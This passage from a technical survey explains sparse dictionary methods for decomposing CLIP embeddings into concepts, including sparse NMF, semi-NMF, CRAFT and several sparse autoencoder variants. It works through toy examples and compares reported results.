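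The atoms need a fixed length because the penalty would otherwise have no effect. The exact code for the photograph of a dog on a beach is (0.35, 0.75), so at λ = 0.1 its penalty is 0.1 × 1.10 = 0.11. If both atoms become ten times as long and both weights a tenth as large, the reconstruction stays the same but the penalty falls to 0.011. Repeating this brings the penalty ever closer to zero, so the atoms would grow without limit while the weights shrank towards zero.

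An upper limit on the atoms' length works as well as a fixed length, since shortening an atom never lowers the penalty. *Decentralized Dictionary Learning Over Time-Varying Digraphs* (Daneshmand, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses a bounded dictionary for a family of problems that includes both NMF and Hoyer's version. Plain NMF needs no limit, because without a penalty the scale of the atoms doesn't matter.

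### One round of the update

Hoyer finds the codes with the update that the 2005 version of K-SVD borrowed:

w ← w × (Dᵀz) / (DᵀDw + λ)

For each atom, the numerator is the atom's dot product with the embedding, and the denominator is its dot product with the current reconstruction, plus λ. The atom's weight grows if the numerator is larger and shrinks if the denominator is larger.

For the dog-and-beach photograph, Dᵀz is (0.8, 0.96). Starting from the code (0.5, 0.5), the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.4), whose dot product with each atom is 0.8. With λ = 0.1, both denominators are 0.9, so the new weights are

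"dog": 0.5 × 0.8/0.9 = 0.444
"beach": 0.5 × 0.96/0.9 = 0.533

Further rounds continue in the same direction.

| Round | "dog" | "beach" | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.533 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 0.411 | 0.569 | 0.110 |
| Limit | 0.2875 | 0.6875 | 0.104 |

The weights converge to the Lasso code for λ = 0.1 because both satisfy the same condition. A positive weight stops changing only when its ratio is 1, which means the atom's dot product with the residual is λ, as it is for active words in a Lasso code.

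The update is gradient descent with a separate step size for each weight, wᵢ/(DᵀDw + λ)ᵢ. This choice of step turns the subtraction into a multiplication. Hoyer proves that the update never increases the objective. He constructs a simpler function that equals the objective at the current code and is never below it elsewhere, then shows that the update minimises this function.

Multiplying by a ratio keeps the weights non-negative, but a weight that starts at zero stays there, so Hoyer starts with strictly positive weights. A positive weight can also shrink towards zero without reaching it. At λ = 0.7, the Lasso gives "dog" a weight of exactly zero, while the update eventually cuts that weight by only about 6.5% per round. Counting active atoms therefore requires a threshold below which a weight counts as zero.

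For the dictionary, Hoyer found no multiplicative rule that was equally efficient and also kept the atoms at length 1. Hoyer instead takes a small step downhill,

D ← D − μ(DW − Z)Wᵀ

where μ is the step size, then replaces negative entries with zero and rescales each atom. A small enough step lowers the objective. The full method alternates between this step and the code update, and may end in a local minimum.

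### What the penalty adds

Hoyer tested the penalty on artificial pictures of 3 × 3 pixels. Each was a random mixture of ten features: six single bars and four double bars made of two adjacent single bars. With ten atoms, the sparse method found all ten features. Plain NMF found the single bars with six atoms, but missed some of them with ten.

Six single bars already rebuild every picture exactly, so learning the double bars would not reduce plain NMF's reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty creates a reason to learn them, because they lower the total weight. A double bar of length 1 needs a total weight of 1 if it has its own atom, but 1.41 if it is built from two single bars with a weight of 0.707 each.

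Similarly, a sparse method may learn a single atom for "dog on a beach" if the combination is common in the training images. The codes then use fewer atoms, but the atoms are no longer the smallest parts.

### Negative coordinates

Plain NMF cannot exactly reconstruct embeddings with negative entries, such as the toy embedding (0.8, −0.6). Non-negative atoms with non-negative weights can only produce non-negative vectors, and the closest of these is (0.8, 0). The residual is (0, −0.6), whose squared length is 0.36. Since the embedding has unit length, NMF leaves at least 36% of its squared norm unexplained, whatever atoms it learns.

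In NMF, the squared reconstruction error of an embedding is at least the sum of its squared negative coordinates. If a centred CLIP embedding has coordinates spread evenly around zero, the negative ones account for about half of its squared length. The cosine similarity between the embedding and its reconstruction then couldn't exceed about 0.71, even with thousands of atoms.

Non-negative atoms are also less useful for CLIP embeddings than for images. A pixel's brightness can be a sum of contributions from different parts, but a coordinate of a CLIP embedding has no such meaning. Applying the same rotation to all the image and text embeddings would leave every cosine unchanged, so CLIP would work equally well, but it would change which atoms are non-negative. The constraint on the atoms therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, unlike a constraint on the codes.

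Several remedies exist, each with a cost.

| Remedy | Effect on (0.8, −0.6) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-NMF | Unchanged; atoms may have negative coordinates | Non-negative codes restrict little unless they are also sparse |
| Convex NMF | Unchanged; atoms are averages of training embeddings | Atoms can't be purer than the images they average |
| Splitting into positive and negative parts | Becomes (0.8, 0, 0, 0.6) | Twice the dimensions, and sums of embeddings no longer survive |
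| Shifting by 0.6 | Becomes (1.4, 0) | Every embedding moves towards one shared direction |
| Using earlier, non-negative activations | Not used | Atoms lie outside the space that images share with text |

### Semi-NMF

Ding, Li and Jordan proposed semi-NMF for data with mixed signs. It keeps the codes non-negative but allows negative entries in the atoms. With the atom (0, −1), for example, the toy embedding equals exactly 0.8 times "dog" plus 0.6 times the new atom.

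With the codes held fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best atoms, D = ZWᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹. The code update has to change because Dᵀz and DᵀD can now contain negative numbers. Ding, Li and Jordan separate each of them into a positive part and the size of its negative part, written with + and −:

w ← w × √[ ((Dᵀz)₊ + (DᵀD)₋w) / ((Dᵀz)₋ + (DᵀD)₊w) ]

Every quantity in the ratio is non-negative, so the weights stay non-negative. Adding λ to the denominator applies the sparsity penalty, provided that the atoms' length is limited.

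Without sparsity, semi-NMF is hardly more restrictive than an SVD, for the same reason that banning negative weights alone restricts little over SpLiCE's centred words. If we add an atom equal to minus the sum of the others to any dictionary of m − 1 atoms, the m atoms add up to zero, so non-negative weights can produce every vector that signed weights on the original atoms could. Semi-NMF with m atoms can therefore fit the data at least as well as an SVD with m − 1. With 513 atoms it can rebuild every 512-dimensional embedding exactly, so finding concepts must depend mostly on the sparsity penalty.

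Non-negative codes do seem to help once other limits are in place. In their revised paper, Li and colleagues trained their label-guided autoencoder on CLIP embeddings with and without the non-negativity constraint. The non-negative version retrieved images better in all 27 comparisons across three CLIP encoders and five datasets. On the fine task for MS COCO with ViT-B/32, it scored 0.765, against 0.646 for the signed version. However, removing the constraint also made the encoder purely linear, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of non-negativity.

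Semi-NMF is also NP-hard. *A Globally Optimal Analytic Solution for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025) acknowledges this but presents a deterministic method that it says is globally optimal and has lower errors than iterative algorithms. A polynomial-time method that solved every case exactly would prove that P = NP, so the claim needs independent confirmation.

### Convex NMF, splitting and shifting

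Convex NMF, from the same paper by Ding, Li and Jordan, requires each atom to be a weighted average of training embeddings, with no negative weights. This keeps the atoms near real data and makes them easy to explain, since we know which images each one averages. But if every photograph of a dog has some background, every average of those photographs has one too, so the method may never isolate the dog. The standard updates also need a lot of memory, because they separate the positive and negative entries of ZᵀZ, which has one row and one column per image. For 100,000 images, that is 10 billion numbers, or about 40 gigabytes in single precision.

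Splitting makes the data non-negative so that ordinary NMF can be used. Each coordinate becomes two, one for its positive part and one for the size of its negative part, so a 512-dimensional embedding becomes a 1,024-dimensional one. Subtracting the second half from the first recovers the original.

Splitting doesn't preserve sums. For example, (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0, −1) is (0.8, 0), which splits into (0.8, 0, 0, 0), but splitting the two vectors before adding them with the same weights gives (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0.6). An embedding that is an exact sum of two concepts may therefore stop being one after the split, which is a serious drawback for methods that assume embeddings are sums of concepts.

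Shifting adds a constant that makes every coordinate non-negative. *SCoCCA* (2026) proposes a different way to decompose CLIP embeddings, and for its NMF baseline it subtracts the lowest value in the whole matrix of image embeddings from every entry. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses embeddings of places rather than CLIP embeddings, and subtracts a separate minimum for each dimension.

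The shift can be much larger than the embeddings themselves. A centred embedding of length 1 with 512 coordinates has a typical coordinate magnitude of about 0.04. Suppose the lowest coordinate in the dataset is −0.2. Subtracting it from every coordinate adds a constant vector of length 0.2 × √512, or about 4.5, to each embedding. Two embeddings with a cosine of zero before the shift would have a cosine of about 0.95 after it.

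The atoms must now rebuild the constant vector as well as the concepts. With atoms of length 1, this takes a total weight of at least about 4.5 per image, so a sparsity penalty falls mostly on the weight used to rebuild the shift. Each atom also contains some of the constant vector, which distorts its cosine similarity with any word embedding. A single extreme coordinate in one image can set the shift for the whole dataset.

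### Activations that are already non-negative

NMF works without any of these changes on layers that end in a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Many image classifiers have such layers, and the first NMF concept methods used them. CLIP's ResNet encoders have them too, but its vision transformers use a smoother function that can output small negative values.

However, atoms from an earlier layer explain a vector other than the final embedding. Text embeddings don't share that layer's space, so we can't compare its atoms directly with words or use them for zero-shot classification. The later layers are also non-linear, so we can't determine how much a concept contributes to the final embedding from its weight in the earlier layer.

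*Sparse CLIP* avoids the problem by training a new model. It puts a ReLU after CLIP's final projection and gives the output many more dimensions, so the embeddings are non-negative and sparse. It cites a 2024 proof that contrastive learning with non-negative outputs is equivalent to NMF. The matrix factorised in that proof describes which inputs occur as pairs, rather than a set of finished embeddings. Training a new model this way may be a good way to build an interpretable one, but it doesn't explain an existing CLIP model.

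### The same problem as K-SVD

If a cap of k active atoms replaces the sparsity penalty in semi-NMF, the objective is the same as that of K-SVD with non-negative codes and signed atoms. Both minimise ‖Z − DW‖² with W ≥ 0, at most k active atoms per embedding and atoms of length 1. K-SVD's atom update is itself a small semi-NMF problem that fits one atom to the residuals of the embeddings that use it.

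Semi-NMF solves for all the atoms while holding all the codes fixed, whereas K-SVD updates one atom and its weights together. If the two give different dictionaries for the same k, the difference comes from how they search rather than from different assumptions about CLIP.

With the sparsity penalty instead of the cap, semi-NMF becomes SpLiCE's Lasso with a learned dictionary. As in the Lasso, the penalty shrinks the weights, and refitting the active weights after training would correct this.

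### How many atoms

People usually run NMF with far fewer atoms than dimensions. The face example used 49 atoms for 361 pixels, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses at most one atom per dimension. On a varied collection of photographs, a dictionary of 20 or 50 atoms can represent only broad concepts, such as people or food. The concepts can be finer if the data are narrow, which is why many applications factorise one class or one word at a time.

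An overcomplete run is uninformative without some form of sparsity. It also needs a lot of memory, because the standard algorithms store a code for every training example and update it at each iteration. For 600,000 embeddings and 4,096 atoms, the codes alone take up about 10 gigabytes.

*DUNE* (2026), which tries to separate the meanings mixed together in single neurons, uses semi-NMF with a penalty on the codes as a baseline. It gives this baseline eight times as many atoms as dimensions and tunes both the penalty and the learning rate. It trains the baseline on a sample of 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) so that the codes fit in a graphics card's memory.

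Training in batches would reduce the memory needed, but each new image would still require its own optimisation. A sparse autoencoder avoids both problems because its encoder computes codes when they are needed.

### CRAFT and image classifiers

Ruihan Zhang and colleagues applied NMF to the activations of ReLU image classifiers in 2021. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) reports that they compared it with k-means clustering and principal component analysis, and found that NMF gave the most interpretable concepts. *Sparks of Explainability* also describes NMF's concepts as particularly easy to interpret, but notes that NMF reconstructs activations less well than principal component analysis and is less sparse than k-means, which uses one atom per input.

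CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization; Fel et al., 2023) made this approach more precise by running NMF on the activations of crops from images of one class. An atom may then stand for part of the picture, such as a wheel, rather than the whole scene. If an atom seems to mix several concepts, CRAFT's recursive step can factorise an earlier layer's activations for the crops that use it.

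CRAFT learns a separate dictionary for each class. Li and colleagues object that methods of this kind don't model how different concepts occur together. If dogs and sofas often appear in the same pictures, a dictionary learned only from dog pictures may include sofas in its dog atoms. SLiCS is meant to avoid this by fitting all of an image's labelled concepts together.

### Semi-NMF in large multimodal models

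In 2024, Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues applied semi-NMF with a sparsity penalty to image-captioning models in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*. They describe this as its first use for extracting concepts. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a similar 2021 factorisation of the language model BERT.

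Their main model, DePALM, passes the output of a frozen CLIP image encoder to a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. For a word such as "dog", they collect the pictures where the word appears in both the model's caption and a human caption. They then take the language model's internal vector as it produces the word. For "dog", this gives 3,693 training vectors of 4,096 dimensions.

Parekh and colleagues use Semi-NMF to decompose these vectors with 20 atoms. They chose 20 because it was roughly the smallest number that halved the reconstruction error. To interpret an atom, they look at the five pictures with the largest weights on it and use the language model's output layer to turn the atom into words.

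Although there were only 20 atoms for "dog", they separated hot dogs from animals. Some stood for black dogs, brown dogs, long-haired dogs, puppies, dogs running or playing, and dogs with cats.

To test the dictionaries, Parekh and colleagues took the most active atom for each new picture and measured how well its words matched the picture. Their score, CLIPScore, is based on the cosine between CLIP's image and text embeddings. They also measured overlap, the average share of an atom's words that another atom has too. The averages over 30 common nouns were:

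| Method | CLIPScore (higher is better) | Overlap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.516 | – |
| Principal component analysis | 0.547 | 0.050 |
| Training vectors with the largest norms | 0.626 | 0.443 |
| k-means | 0.637 | 0.452 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.631 | 0.156 |
| Human captions | 0.763 | – |

Semi-NMF's atoms repeat one another much less than those from k-means, and its words match the pictures about as well. Parekh and colleagues analysed eight other words separately, and the difference in CLIPScore between the two methods was statistically significant for only two of them. Semi-NMF did better on "cat", and k-means did better on "cake".

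Changing the number of atoms to 10, 30 or 50 made little difference to CLIPScore, and overlap generally fell as the number rose. This suggests the method can support larger dictionaries, though 50 atoms is still far from overcomplete.

Parekh and colleagues also checked whether four "dog" atoms each stood for one thing. They labelled about 160 test pictures by hand and looked at those where an atom's weight was more than half its maximum. The hot-dog atom matched its concept in all of these pictures, the black-dog atom in 93%, and the atom for brown or orange dogs in 76%. The bulldog atom matched in only 50%, because it also responded to toy dogs. Rarer concepts seem more likely to share an atom, but four atoms are too few to establish this.

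These results are weak evidence about CLIP's own embeddings. In Parekh and colleagues' experiments, the CLIPScore for "dog" was 0.610 with the CLIP encoder, 0.611 with an encoder trained on ImageNet labels, and 0.602 with one trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. Much of the structure that semi-NMF found therefore probably arises in the language model. The method also needs a new dictionary for every word, so covering 1,000 words would take 1,000 dictionaries and 20,000 atoms.

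### Tests on CLIP's final embeddings

Few studies test NMF directly on CLIP's final embeddings. *SCoCCA* includes an NMF baseline, but it applies plain NMF to shifted data, and the shift introduces distortions. The Kempner Institute comparison included semi-NMF and used 600,000 normalised embeddings of MS COCO. Sparse autoencoders performed best, and they explained more of the variance than semi-NMF at every fixed level of sparsity.

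This result is odd, because a perfectly optimised semi-NMF could not do worse than the autoencoders on its training data. The autoencoders in the test also combined signed atoms with non-negative weights, so any dictionary and codes they found were also possible solutions for semi-NMF. If both methods had the same number of atoms, the semi-NMF optimiser must have missed a better solution.

Poor local minima could explain this, as could shrinkage if the semi-NMF run penalised the weights. To check, one could start semi-NMF from the autoencoder's dictionary and codes, then refit the active weights without a penalty. Without this check, the test shows that autoencoders are easier to train well on CLIP embeddings, but not that semi-NMF's assumptions are wrong.

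The test also measured only reconstruction and sparsity, so it doesn't show which method's atoms make better concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that semi-NMF has found features competitive with those of sparse autoencoders in small evaluations, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

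## Sparse autoencoders trained on CLIP embeddings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a feedforward encoder together with its dictionary, so it can code a new embedding in one step. This speed makes very large training sets practical, but the codes are usually less accurate than those found by a good search over the same atoms.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

As before, the code is w = σ(Eᵀ(z − b₀) + b) and the reconstruction is ẑ = Dw + b₀. Each atom has a column in E, which determines how strongly the atom responds to an embedding, and a column in D, which is the direction the atom adds to the reconstruction. An SAE has tied weights if E = D.

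Training uses gradient descent to lower the average, over many embeddings, of

‖z − ẑ‖² + λR(w) + αA

R penalizes codes that aren't sparse, and A is an optional term that brings unused atoms back into use. Some variants need no R because σ limits the number of active atoms. As in sparse NMF, the atoms usually have length 1 so that a penalty on the weights has an effect.

Training in batches keeps memory use low. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) used a single graphics card to run 100,000 training steps on batches of 4,096 CLIP vectors, or about 410 million vectors counting repeats.

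SAEs, like K-SVD, can end up with unused atoms. An atom that activates on no training embedding gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it may never recover. The term A addresses this, as does periodically giving such atoms new random directions.

### How the variants make codes sparse

The function σ turns each atom's score, Eᵀ(z − b₀) + b, into its weight. Suppose a dictionary has four atoms. The first row of this table gives their scores for two photographs, one of a plain mug and one of a crowded street. The other rows give the codes that different versions of σ would produce.

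| Method | Plain mug | Crowded street |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| ReLU, after lowering every score by 0.3 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.3 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 on average | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0 |

ReLU only replaces negative scores with zero, so autoencoders that use it usually add an L1 penalty to make the codes sparse. This penalty sets R to the sum of the weights, as in the Lasso. Training then lowers the scores until the weak ones fall below zero. It also lowers the strong ones, so the code has the same shrinkage as a Lasso code.

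JumpReLU avoids shrinkage by leaving scores above a learned threshold unchanged. TopK avoids it by keeping only the k highest scores, and needs no sparsity penalty. But like K-SVD with a fixed k, TopK uses as many atoms for the mug as for the street.

BatchTopK keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, which lets the number of active atoms vary between pictures while fixing the average. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the comparison across the batch, so a picture's code doesn't depend on the other pictures in its batch. The Kempner Institute researchers chose BatchTopK for their study of CLIP because it reconstructed slightly better than the other SAEs at equal sparsity. They also found that TopK and BatchTopK trained more stably than the alternatives and needed less tuning.

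Matryoshka training changes the loss rather than σ, and it comes in two forms. Pach and colleagues divide the dictionary into four nested groups, which contain the first sixteenth, about a fifth, just under half, and all of the atoms. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors of all four groups, so the smallest group is trained to reconstruct the embedding as well as possible on its own. This favours broad concepts in the smallest group, as in DB-KSVD, but DB-KSVD fits each later group only to the residual.

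Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, instead nest the values of k. They reconstruct each embedding from its single highest-scoring atom, then from the top 2, 4, 8 and so on, and minimise

α₁‖z − ẑ₁‖² + α₂‖z − ẑ₂‖² + … + α_h‖z − ẑ_h‖²

where ẑᵢ uses the top 2ⁱ or so atoms. The coefficients αᵢ are either all equal or larger for small k. After training, the user can keep any number of atoms, or drop the limit and keep every positive score. Zaigrajew and colleagues mostly drop the limit, which leads to very long codes.

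### Which CLIP vector to decompose

"An SAE trained on CLIP" can mean several things. CLIP's vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. An additional token, called CLS, collects information about the whole image. After the last layer, CLIP projects the CLS token into the space that images share with text to produce the embedding.

An SAE trained on the final embedding decomposes the same vector as SpLiCE, and its atoms lie in the same space as word embeddings. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind, as did the Kempner Institute researchers. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on both the final projection and the CLS token after each of four inner layers.

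Other studies use the patch tokens to locate a concept within a picture. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trains an SAE on all the tokens from an intermediate layer. An atom's weights on the patches form a rough map of where the concept appears, and their average measures how strongly it is present. *CFM* (2026) applies a Matryoshka SAE to refined patch tokens from the last layer, and argues that concepts learned from the pooled embedding can't be located this way.

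Locating concepts is useful, but SpLiCE addresses a different problem. Atoms from inner layers also have the same drawback as NMF on earlier activations, because they don't lie in the space that images share with text. *CFM* reports that its refined last-layer tokens stay close enough to that space to be described with CLIP's text encoder.

### What a single layer gives up

The photograph of a dog on a beach shows how a feedforward encoder can go wrong. Its embedding is z = (0.8, 0.6), and the atoms are "dog" = (1, 0) and "beach" = (0.6, 0.8). An SAE with tied weights, no offset b₀ and a threshold of 0.1 subtracts 0.1 from the embedding's dot product with each atom. The dot products are 0.8 and 0.96, so the code is (0.70, 0.86), whereas the Lasso with λ = 0.1 gives (0.2875, 0.6875).

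The SAE's weights are too large because its scores include the part the two atoms share twice, as do the photograph's cosines with those atoms. The rebuilt vector is (1.216, 0.688), which is about 40% too long. Its direction is still close to the photograph's, with a cosine of 0.992, but "dog" has 45% of the total weight, compared with 32% in the exact code.

Untying the weights fixes this for two atoms. The encoder column for "dog" can be (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to "beach", so the beach adds nothing to the score for "dog". Likewise, the column for "beach" can be (0, 1.25), which is perpendicular to "dog". The scores are then 0.35 and 0.75, the exact code. Subtracting 0.0625 from each gives the Lasso's code. The same two columns give exact codes for every photograph that is a non-negative sum of these two atoms.

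The fix fails once the dictionary is overcomplete. With a third atom, "sofa" = (0.6, −0.8), a photograph of a dog on a sofa made of 0.35 "dog" and 0.75 "sofa" has the embedding (0.8, −0.6). The column (1, −0.75) now gives "dog" a score of 1.25 instead of 0.35, because it is perpendicular to "beach" but not to "sofa". The column (1, 0.75) would give the right "dog" score for the sofa picture but the wrong one for the beach picture. In two dimensions, no column other than zero is perpendicular to both "beach" and "sofa".

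An offset doesn't solve the problem either. The column (1, 0) with an offset of −0.45 gives "dog" the correct weight of 0.35 in both photographs, but a weight of 0.55 instead of 1 in a photograph of a dog alone. The Lasso finds the correct weights for all three photographs, apart from its usual shrinkage, because it solves for each photograph's weights separately.

TopK would also get the weight wrong. With the column (1, −0.75) for "dog", the corresponding columns for the other atoms and k = 2, it correctly selects "dog" and "sofa" for the sofa picture, but still gives "dog" a weight of 1.25. A possible fix is to let the encoder select the atoms and then refit their weights by non-negative least squares, which is a small problem with 20 active atoms.

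The overlap is less serious in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, an atom pointing in a random direction typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.04 with an embedding. If an embedding of length 1 is an equal mix of 20 nearly perpendicular atoms, each has a weight of about 0.22. A threshold between these values separates active atoms from inactive ones fairly well. With 200 active atoms, however, each weight would be only about 0.07, and the two groups would be much harder to tell apart. The encoder should also work poorly for concepts with similar atoms, such as breeds of dog.

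### The amortisation gap

A method amortises inference when it learns one function for all inputs instead of solving a separate problem for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) treats an SAE as amortised sparse coding. The amortisation gap is how far the encoder's code falls short of the best code for the same dictionary. In the two-atom example with tied weights, Hoyer's objective is 0.246 for the SAE's code and 0.104 for the Lasso's, a gap of about 0.14. A gap can arise because the encoder is too simple or because training hasn't found the encoder's best parameters.

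*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder made of one linear layer and a simple non-linear function can't recover every sparse code, however long it is trained. The proof covers codes with at most k active atoms, where k is at least 2, and a dictionary of m atoms in d dimensions, where m is greater than d. It assumes that an ideal method could recover every such code, which requires roughly k log(m/k) dimensions and atoms that don't overlap too much. The encoder can't recover them all because its scores are a linear function of the embedding, so they vary in at most d dimensions, while the codes spread over all m.

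With 4,096 atoms and k = 20, k log(m/k) is about 106, well below CLIP's 512 dimensions, so the theorem is relevant to typical CLIP dictionaries, though real atoms may overlap more than it allows. The theorem also covers all possible sparse codes, while an SAE only has to handle combinations that occur in photographs, so the gap could be small in practice.

O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and 3 active atoms per example. They scored each method by the correlation between its weights and the true ones:

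- When the true dictionary was known, replacing the single layer with a larger network raised the correlation by nearly 10%. Keeping the SAE's encoder as a starting point and then optimising each code did best.
- When the methods had to learn both dictionary and codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE on codes. Its atoms were also about 10% closer to the true ones.
- With 1,000 atoms, 200 dimensions and 20 active atoms, the gap was larger still.

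The second result suggests that a poor encoder can also lead to a worse dictionary, which would affect concept quality. Replacing the encoder after training would then fix only part of the problem. However, the true weights in these tests came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative, and the gap may differ for non-negative codes.

The experiments also included activations from the language model GPT-2, using 16,896 atoms in 768 dimensions. GPT-4o described a sample of 500 atoms per method, and a second copy of GPT-4o predicted from each description when the atom would be active.

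| Encoder | Relative squared error | Active atoms | Median score of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer (SAE) | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

The network with a hidden layer did better than the SAE on all three measures. Some researchers prefer simple encoders because a powerful one might extract features that the model doesn't use, but the added power here did not make the atoms harder to describe. After O'Neill and colleagues discarded the smallest weights from sparse coding, it used about half as many atoms as the SAE, with a slightly larger error. They say their sparse coding was not well tuned. They did not test TopK encoders or CLIP, and the gap may be different for CLIP embeddings.

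### Matching pursuit inside an autoencoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) replaces the feedforward encoder with matching pursuit. The resulting model, MP-SAE, runs a fixed number of pursuit steps on each embedding and learns its dictionary by gradient descent, like any SAE.

MP-SAE reduces double counting because it fits each atom only to the residual left by the previous ones. For the dog-and-beach photograph, its two-step code is (0.224, 0.96), which leaves a squared error of 0.028, compared with 0.181 for the tied encoder. But the search is still greedy. For the dog on the sofa, it would pick "sofa" and then "beach", because the residual after removing "sofa" is closer to "beach" than to "dog".

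Costa and colleagues compared MP-SAE with standard SAEs on the final-layer tokens of CLIP and three other vision models, using dictionaries with 25 times as many atoms as dimensions. MP-SAE explained more of the variance for all four models at every comparable level of sparsity. This is the most direct evidence that a better encoder helps with CLIP, but each method learned its own dictionary, so the improvement doesn't measure the amortisation gap alone. Recoding CLIP embeddings over a fixed SAE dictionary would isolate that gap.

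MP-SAE also lets the user change the number of active atoms after training, because an extra step never increases the reconstruction error. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs could get worse when k differed from its training value. Costa and colleagues suggest that a TopK dictionary specialises in sums of exactly the number of atoms used in training.

MP-SAE learns a more coherent dictionary than a standard SAE, but the atoms it selects for any one input overlap less. This suits hierarchies of concepts, in which "dog" and "poodle" might each need an atom. In an artificial test with 20 concepts, some nested within others, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs merged the specific concepts with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both the levels and these relations, unless the concepts within a level overlapped strongly.

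MP-SAE is slower than a standard SAE. It is also unclear how much a better encoder helps in practice, because Valentin and colleagues found that newer SAEs roughly matched DB-KSVD on most measures for language models.

### How sparse is 80% sparse?

Zaigrajew and colleagues report the best reconstructions of CLIP's final embeddings, with a cosine similarity to the originals of 0.99 at about 80% sparsity. They trained their autoencoders on images from CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million captioned pictures, and tested them on ImageNet. Sparsity here is the share of weights that are zero, so the number of active atoms depends on the dictionary's size.

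This table converts the shares for a dictionary of 6,144 atoms and 768-dimensional CLIP embeddings. "Predictions kept" is how often a linear classifier predicts the same class from the rebuilt embedding as from the original.

| SAE | Zeros | Active atoms | Variance unexplained | Predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 55% | about 2,750 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 65% | about 2,160 | 0.4% | 99.4% |
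| Matryoshka, equal coefficients | 75% | about 1,550 | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Matryoshka, larger coefficients for small k | 83% | about 1,050 | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| TopK, k = 256 | at least 96% | at most 256 | 1.1% | 98.7% |
| TopK, k = 64 | at least 99% | at most 64 | 17.2% | 93.0% |

The percentage of zeros for TopK follows from k, the number of atoms it allows to be active. Zaigrajew and colleagues report 90% and 95% zeros for these two rows, which would mean about 614 and 307 active atoms, more than k allows, so their sparsity figures may be unreliable.

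The Matryoshka codes have more active atoms than the embedding has dimensions. As with SpLiCE's 512-word codes, accurate reconstruction with that many atoms is little evidence that the atoms represent concepts. For example, an SAE with tied weights and a ReLU can reconstruct every embedding exactly if its atoms are the 768 coordinate axes and their opposites. It uses one atom per coordinate, so adding unused atoms to reach 6,144 makes its codes 87.5% zeros. Without learning anything from data, this SAE would beat the Matryoshka SAE on both sparsity and reconstruction.

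The results at small k are more relevant to explanations. When Zaigrajew and colleagues kept only the largest weights, the Matryoshka SAE reconstructed slightly worse at the shortest code lengths than a TopK SAE trained with k = 32. It overtook the TopK SAE as they kept more weights, because TopK stopped improving soon after the k used in training. Matryoshka training is therefore a good choice for a single dictionary that must work with both short and long codes. It also left only 4 to 22 of 6,144 atoms unused in training, compared with about 300 for TopK.

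Zaigrajew and colleagues matched atoms with words and verified over 120 concepts, about 2% of the 6,144 atoms. The other atoms may still be meaningful, since the vocabulary might lack a word for them. The verified concepts include colours, "smile", "trio" for groups of three, and nationalities such as "germany".

Changing these atoms' weights shifted the predictions of a gender classifier trained on CLIP embeddings of celebrity portraits. Raising "bearded" or "glasses" pushed its predictions towards male, and raising "blonde" pushed them towards female. In image search, raising the "germany" weight for a photograph of an Irish police vehicle changed the second-closest match to a German police vehicle. Such tests show that an atom has the expected effect, which can't be seen from a list of matching pictures.

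### Whether one atom means one thing

Pach and colleagues used short codes, with an average of 20 active atoms, and studied whether each atom is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single concept. Their score averages the cosine between the DINOv2 embeddings of two pictures over many pairs, giving more weight to pairs in which both pictures activate the atom strongly. An atom that responds only to koalas gets a high score, while one that responds to both phones and rulers gets a low one.

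A user study supports the score. In each of 1,000 questions, people saw the top pictures for two atoms and chose the more uniform set. Their majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement rose from 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1 to 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

The highest-scoring coordinate of CLIP's final embedding scored 0.01. The best atom of a BatchTopK SAE scored 0.57 with as many atoms as the embedding has dimensions, 0.81 with 8 times as many, and 1.00 with 64 times as many. Requiring sparse codes was therefore enough to produce a much more uniform atom, even without using more atoms than dimensions.

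The increase with dictionary size is harder to interpret because these figures are maxima. The best of 49,000 atoms would probably score higher than the best of 768 even if the typical atom were no better. An atom that responds to just a few nearly identical pictures would also score close to 1. Matryoshka SAEs had higher maxima than BatchTopK SAEs for most dictionary sizes in the inner layers.

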